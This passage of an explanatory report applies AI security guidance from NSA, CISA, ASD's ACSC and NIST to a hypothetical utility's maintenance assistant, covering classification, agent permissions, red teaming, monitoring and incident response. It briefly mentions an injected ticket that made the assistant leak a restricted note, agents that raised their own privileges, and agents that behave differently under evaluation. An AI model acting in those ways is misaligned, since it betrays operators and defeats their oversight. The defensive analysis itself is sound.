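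At Eastmarch, the list would start with the forecasting model and the assistant. A search might also turn up a new transformer monitor that sends temperatures to a model in its manufacturer's cloud. Someone in maintenance would have to take responsibility for it, find out what data it sends and decide whether the AI feature is worth keeping. Private operators in the United States have no general duty to keep such a list, but a 2022 law requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

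### Data provenance and classification

Several of the ten practices in NSA's data security sheet, such as encryption, secure storage and secure deletion, apply to any sensitive data. The signatures and provenance ledger described earlier matter most for AI. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the change, and a permanently cropped image should get its own entry in the ledger. NSA also wants operators who update a model with users' feedback to protect that feedback as carefully as training data. As the meter example showed, signatures can't verify that the original reading was true.

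The same sheet advises operators to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. For example, Eastmarch could classify each of the assistant's answers at the level of the most sensitive document in the prompt.

| Documents in the prompt | Classification of the answer | Who may read a work order that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual for the cooling fan | General | Staff and contractors |
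| Manual and an internal fault report | Internal | Staff |
| Manual, fault report and the planner's note on Alder | Restricted | Planners and control-room engineers |

If the maintenance system enforced this rule, the assistant could not put the Alder note in an order that a contractor can read, even if nobody recognised the injected instruction. But the rule would also restrict harmless answers, so the crew sent to repair the fan could not read "replace the bearing" if the note happened to be in the prompt.

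Megas and colleagues apply a similar rule to models, considering a model as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access in use. If Eastmarch had accepted the vendor's offer to fine-tune the assistant on the Alder note, it would have to treat the whole model as restricted.

### Limits on access and autonomy

ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice rules out Eastmarch's current assistant, which reads topology notes and opens work orders. Eastmarch could remove the notes from the assistant's index, or remove the work-order tool so the assistant only answers questions.

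The agencies also recommend that the system check an agent's permissions each time the agent acts, since an approval given when it started may be out of date. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges, which some of the agents in Baig and colleagues' experiment managed to do. Finally, they advise operators to give agents little autonomy at first and increase it as the operators gain experience.

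The guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for those with high stakes. If two agents each wrongly approve 10 percent of malicious requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1 percent. But if they share an underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, and both could approve close to 10 percent.

CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT). It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

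### Adversarial testing

CISA recommends testing AI in stages. Operators can begin with simple simulations, move to realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then test the system in production. They should keep real operational data out of the test systems, which may be less secure.

For agents, ASD's ACSC recommends red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and testing under different conditions, such as with other tools or other agents present. It also recommends collecting several responses to the same prompt, because an agent's behaviour varies. If an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of runs and the runs are independent, a single run has a 98 percent chance of not showing the problem, while 150 runs have about a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once.

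Testers can use AI 100-2 to plan which attacks to try. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For example, Eastmarch's testers might notice that they had tried hostile tickets, which affect the assistant while it is in use, but not false meter readings, which affect the forecasting model's training.

ASD's ACSC warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good result is limited evidence of how they will behave in operation. NSA also says that operators need to revalidate a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it.

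### Monitoring

CISA asks operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to track which systems and accounts send data out of the network. ASD's ACSC adds that operators should monitor an agent's internal steps, and that agents should not be able to write to the logs, because an agent that an attacker has taken over could delete the evidence.

The October 2026 guidance adds a measurement, the number of tokens that an AI system processes. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies suggest sending token counts to the software that collects a company's security alerts, because an unusual increase may be a sign of data theft. It may also be a sign of an attempt to use up the company's quota (denial-of-tokens) or run up its bill (denial-of-wallet).

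Agents can use tokens quickly because they often process earlier text again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, n steps require

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

Ten steps take 55,000 tokens, and 50 steps take 1,275,000. A malicious ticket that sent Eastmarch's assistant into a long loop could therefore exhaust its daily quota and lock out the engineers. Token counts would help reveal such an attack, but they wouldn't rise noticeably if a thief asked the assistant five ordinary-looking questions a day.

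### Fallback

CISA recommends that any process that uses AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI system's performance must become before they switch. Eastmarch might replace its forecasting model with a simple temperature formula if the forecast missed actual demand by more than 60 megawatts on three evenings in a row.

Staff also need to practise their manual skills, because relying on AI can erode them. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

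The token guidance covers AI services that become unavailable or too expensive. According to ExecutiveGov, it divides AI uses into three tiers. The first is cyber defence and incident response, the second is core business functions such as compliance and policy analysis, and the third is routine tasks such as drafting e-mails, which an organisation can slow down when demand is high. The agencies acknowledge that reserving capacity for the top tier costs extra. They recommend using smaller or local models for simple tasks, having several providers, and keeping manual alternatives ready in critical infrastructure.

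### Incident response

When an incident involves an AI system, Megas and colleagues suggest reducing the model's access to data, tools or networks, using the logs to find the cause, and restoring a stable version of the model. Staff may also need to restore an earlier version of the dataset. CISA wants operators to cover AI failures in their physical safety procedures as well as their cybersecurity plans.

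After the theft of the Alder note, Eastmarch would first switch off the assistant's ability to open work orders. It would then search the logs for every prompt that included the contractor's ticket, remove the ticket from the index and withdraw any orders that contained topology data. Restoring an older model would not help, because the ticket never changed the model's weights.

### Supplier duties

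Since Eastmarch can't inspect its assistant's model, it depends on what the vendor agrees to in the contract. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to

- explain which AI features a product contains and where its models run;
- provide a list of the software components;
- state whether they train models on the customer's data, and where they store it;
- let the customer switch off AI features under agreed conditions;
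- warn the customer if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Customers should also ask whether the product can work on their own premises or without a constant internet connection.

NSA suggests that buyers strongly consider asking dataset and model suppliers for a formal certificate that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak guarantee, because a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. Eastmarch would learn more by asking which tests the supplier ran and what the results were.

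### How the draft Profile adds AI to an existing framework

The Cybersecurity Framework divides its six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) into 106 specific outcomes. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues add any considerations particular to AI. They also rate its priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), separately for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Outcomes rated 3 are less urgent but still important.

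The outcome PR.DS-10 concerns data in use, meaning data that a program is currently processing.

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in use |
| General AI consideration | An AI system could leak any sensitive data it can access |
| Securing AI systems | Priority 1. Retrieval by meaning is harder to control than a fixed database query |
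| Using AI for defence | Priority 1. Minimise sensitive data in prompts, redact it and filter outputs |
| Resisting attackers who use AI | Priority 3. Standard practices apply |
| Related controls in SP 800-53 | Include AC-04, on the flow of information, and SI-10, on checking inputs |

The outcome applies to all software, so Eastmarch's security programme would already include it. The AI consideration would point the team to the assistant's search index, and the high priority would be a reason to deal with it early. AC-04 would then lead them to a rule that blocks topology data from flowing into work orders. Once finished, the overlay for agents could specify how to adapt such a control to an AI system.

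In many rows, Megas and colleagues write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which limits the extra work. Some of their judgements are questionable. For stored data, they list poisoning as a concern but recommend the same remedies as for other software, such as encryption and backups. Neither would help Eastmarch if a tampered sensor had sent false readings. They also give incident plans a 3 for securing AI systems, although an ordinary plan could leave the contractor's ticket in the index.

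NIST discussed the draft Profile with government, industry and academic participants in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes, including the need for consistent terms and worked use cases, and concern about how stable the Profile would remain over time.

### Where the documents conflict

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but their token guidance gives cyber defence priority for AI capacity. Defending a power company's network is risky and sensitive. The two documents are compatible if the AI only advises human analysts, but harder to reconcile if it acts alone. Megas and colleagues describe security teams experimenting with groups of agents that detect and respond to attacks. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent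 agency of ASD's ACSC, advised organisations to balance innovation with security and consider how to halt agents. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again told individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An operator could reasonably conclude that an agent may monitor its network but needs a person's approval before disconnecting anything.

Using several AI providers makes an outage less serious, but it conflicts with CISA's advice to avoid sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. In the earlier example, eight administrators and 12 support staff at the vendor could read the Alder note. A second provider of the same size would raise that number from 20 to 40. Eastmarch could avoid this by using the second provider only for questions about equipment manuals.

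An append-only ledger also conflicts with the need to delete data, as NSA acknowledges. One solution is to store the data elsewhere and keep only its hash in the ledger, so that Eastmarch can delete a customer's record without breaking the chain of entries. For short values such as phone numbers, the hash would also need a secret key, because otherwise someone could hash all ten million possible seven-digit numbers and see which one matches.

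### What a small utility can afford

A large power company might have a team for each of these tasks, while a small waterworks may have one or two people to run all its computers. Suppose a waterworks like this uses an assistant like Eastmarch's and can spare 40 working days a year for AI security.

| Measure | Working days in the first year |
|---|---|
| List the AI systems and name an owner for each | 2 |
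| Switch off unused AI features | 1 |
| Replace free text in automated work orders | 2 |
| Add data clauses when a contract comes up for renewal | 3 |
| Practise working without the AI systems | 4 |
| Test the assistant with hostile documents | 20 |
| Build a signed ledger of training data | 40 |
| Build a test system with real industrial controllers | 120 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The first six measures take 32 days, so the waterworks would have time for them but not for the last two. It might also have trouble getting the contract clauses, because a large supplier has little reason to change its terms for a small customer.

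The simplest option may be to do without the AI system. CISA tells operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs, and ASD's ACSC suggests that organisations could eliminate some low-value tasks instead of giving them to an AI agent.

Placing more of the duties on suppliers also makes economic sense. If 500 utilities bought the same assistant and each spent 20 days testing it, they would spend 10,000 days in total, much of it repeating the same tests. The supplier could run the common tests once and share the results, leaving each utility to check its own documents and permissions. The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the companies that develop them.

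### Is there evidence that the guidance reduces harm?

There is little public evidence that organisations following this guidance suffer less harm. Megas and colleagues say that they chose the priorities in their draft subjectively, based on observations in the field and expert opinion.

The evidence for individual measures is better, but uneven. In the experiments described earlier, restricting what an agent could do with data stopped most or all of the attacks tested, but often made the agent much less useful. Filters did much worse once attackers adapted to them. ASD's ACSC recommends both kinds of measure and says only that input controls can partly reduce many common risks. An operator with a small budget should therefore restrict the agent's access before buying a filter.

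Measuring the effect of a whole programme would take a very large study. Suppose 2 percent of operators have an AI security incident each year and the guidance would halve that to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need to spend a year following about 2,300 operators who used the guidance and 2,300 who did not.

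Better monitoring could also make a successful programme look like a failure. If an operator has ten incidents a year and notices 20 percent of them, it records two. If the guidance halves the number of incidents to five but raises the share the operator notices to 60 percent, the operator records three.

Operators also need measures of success that relate to security. In CISA's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, the targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. The system could meet all three while someone was stealing its training data. Eastmarch could also record how many test attacks succeed after each update and how long its staff take to disable the assistant in a drill. These figures would show whether the company's defences were improving, though they would not prove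 that it had suffered less harm.
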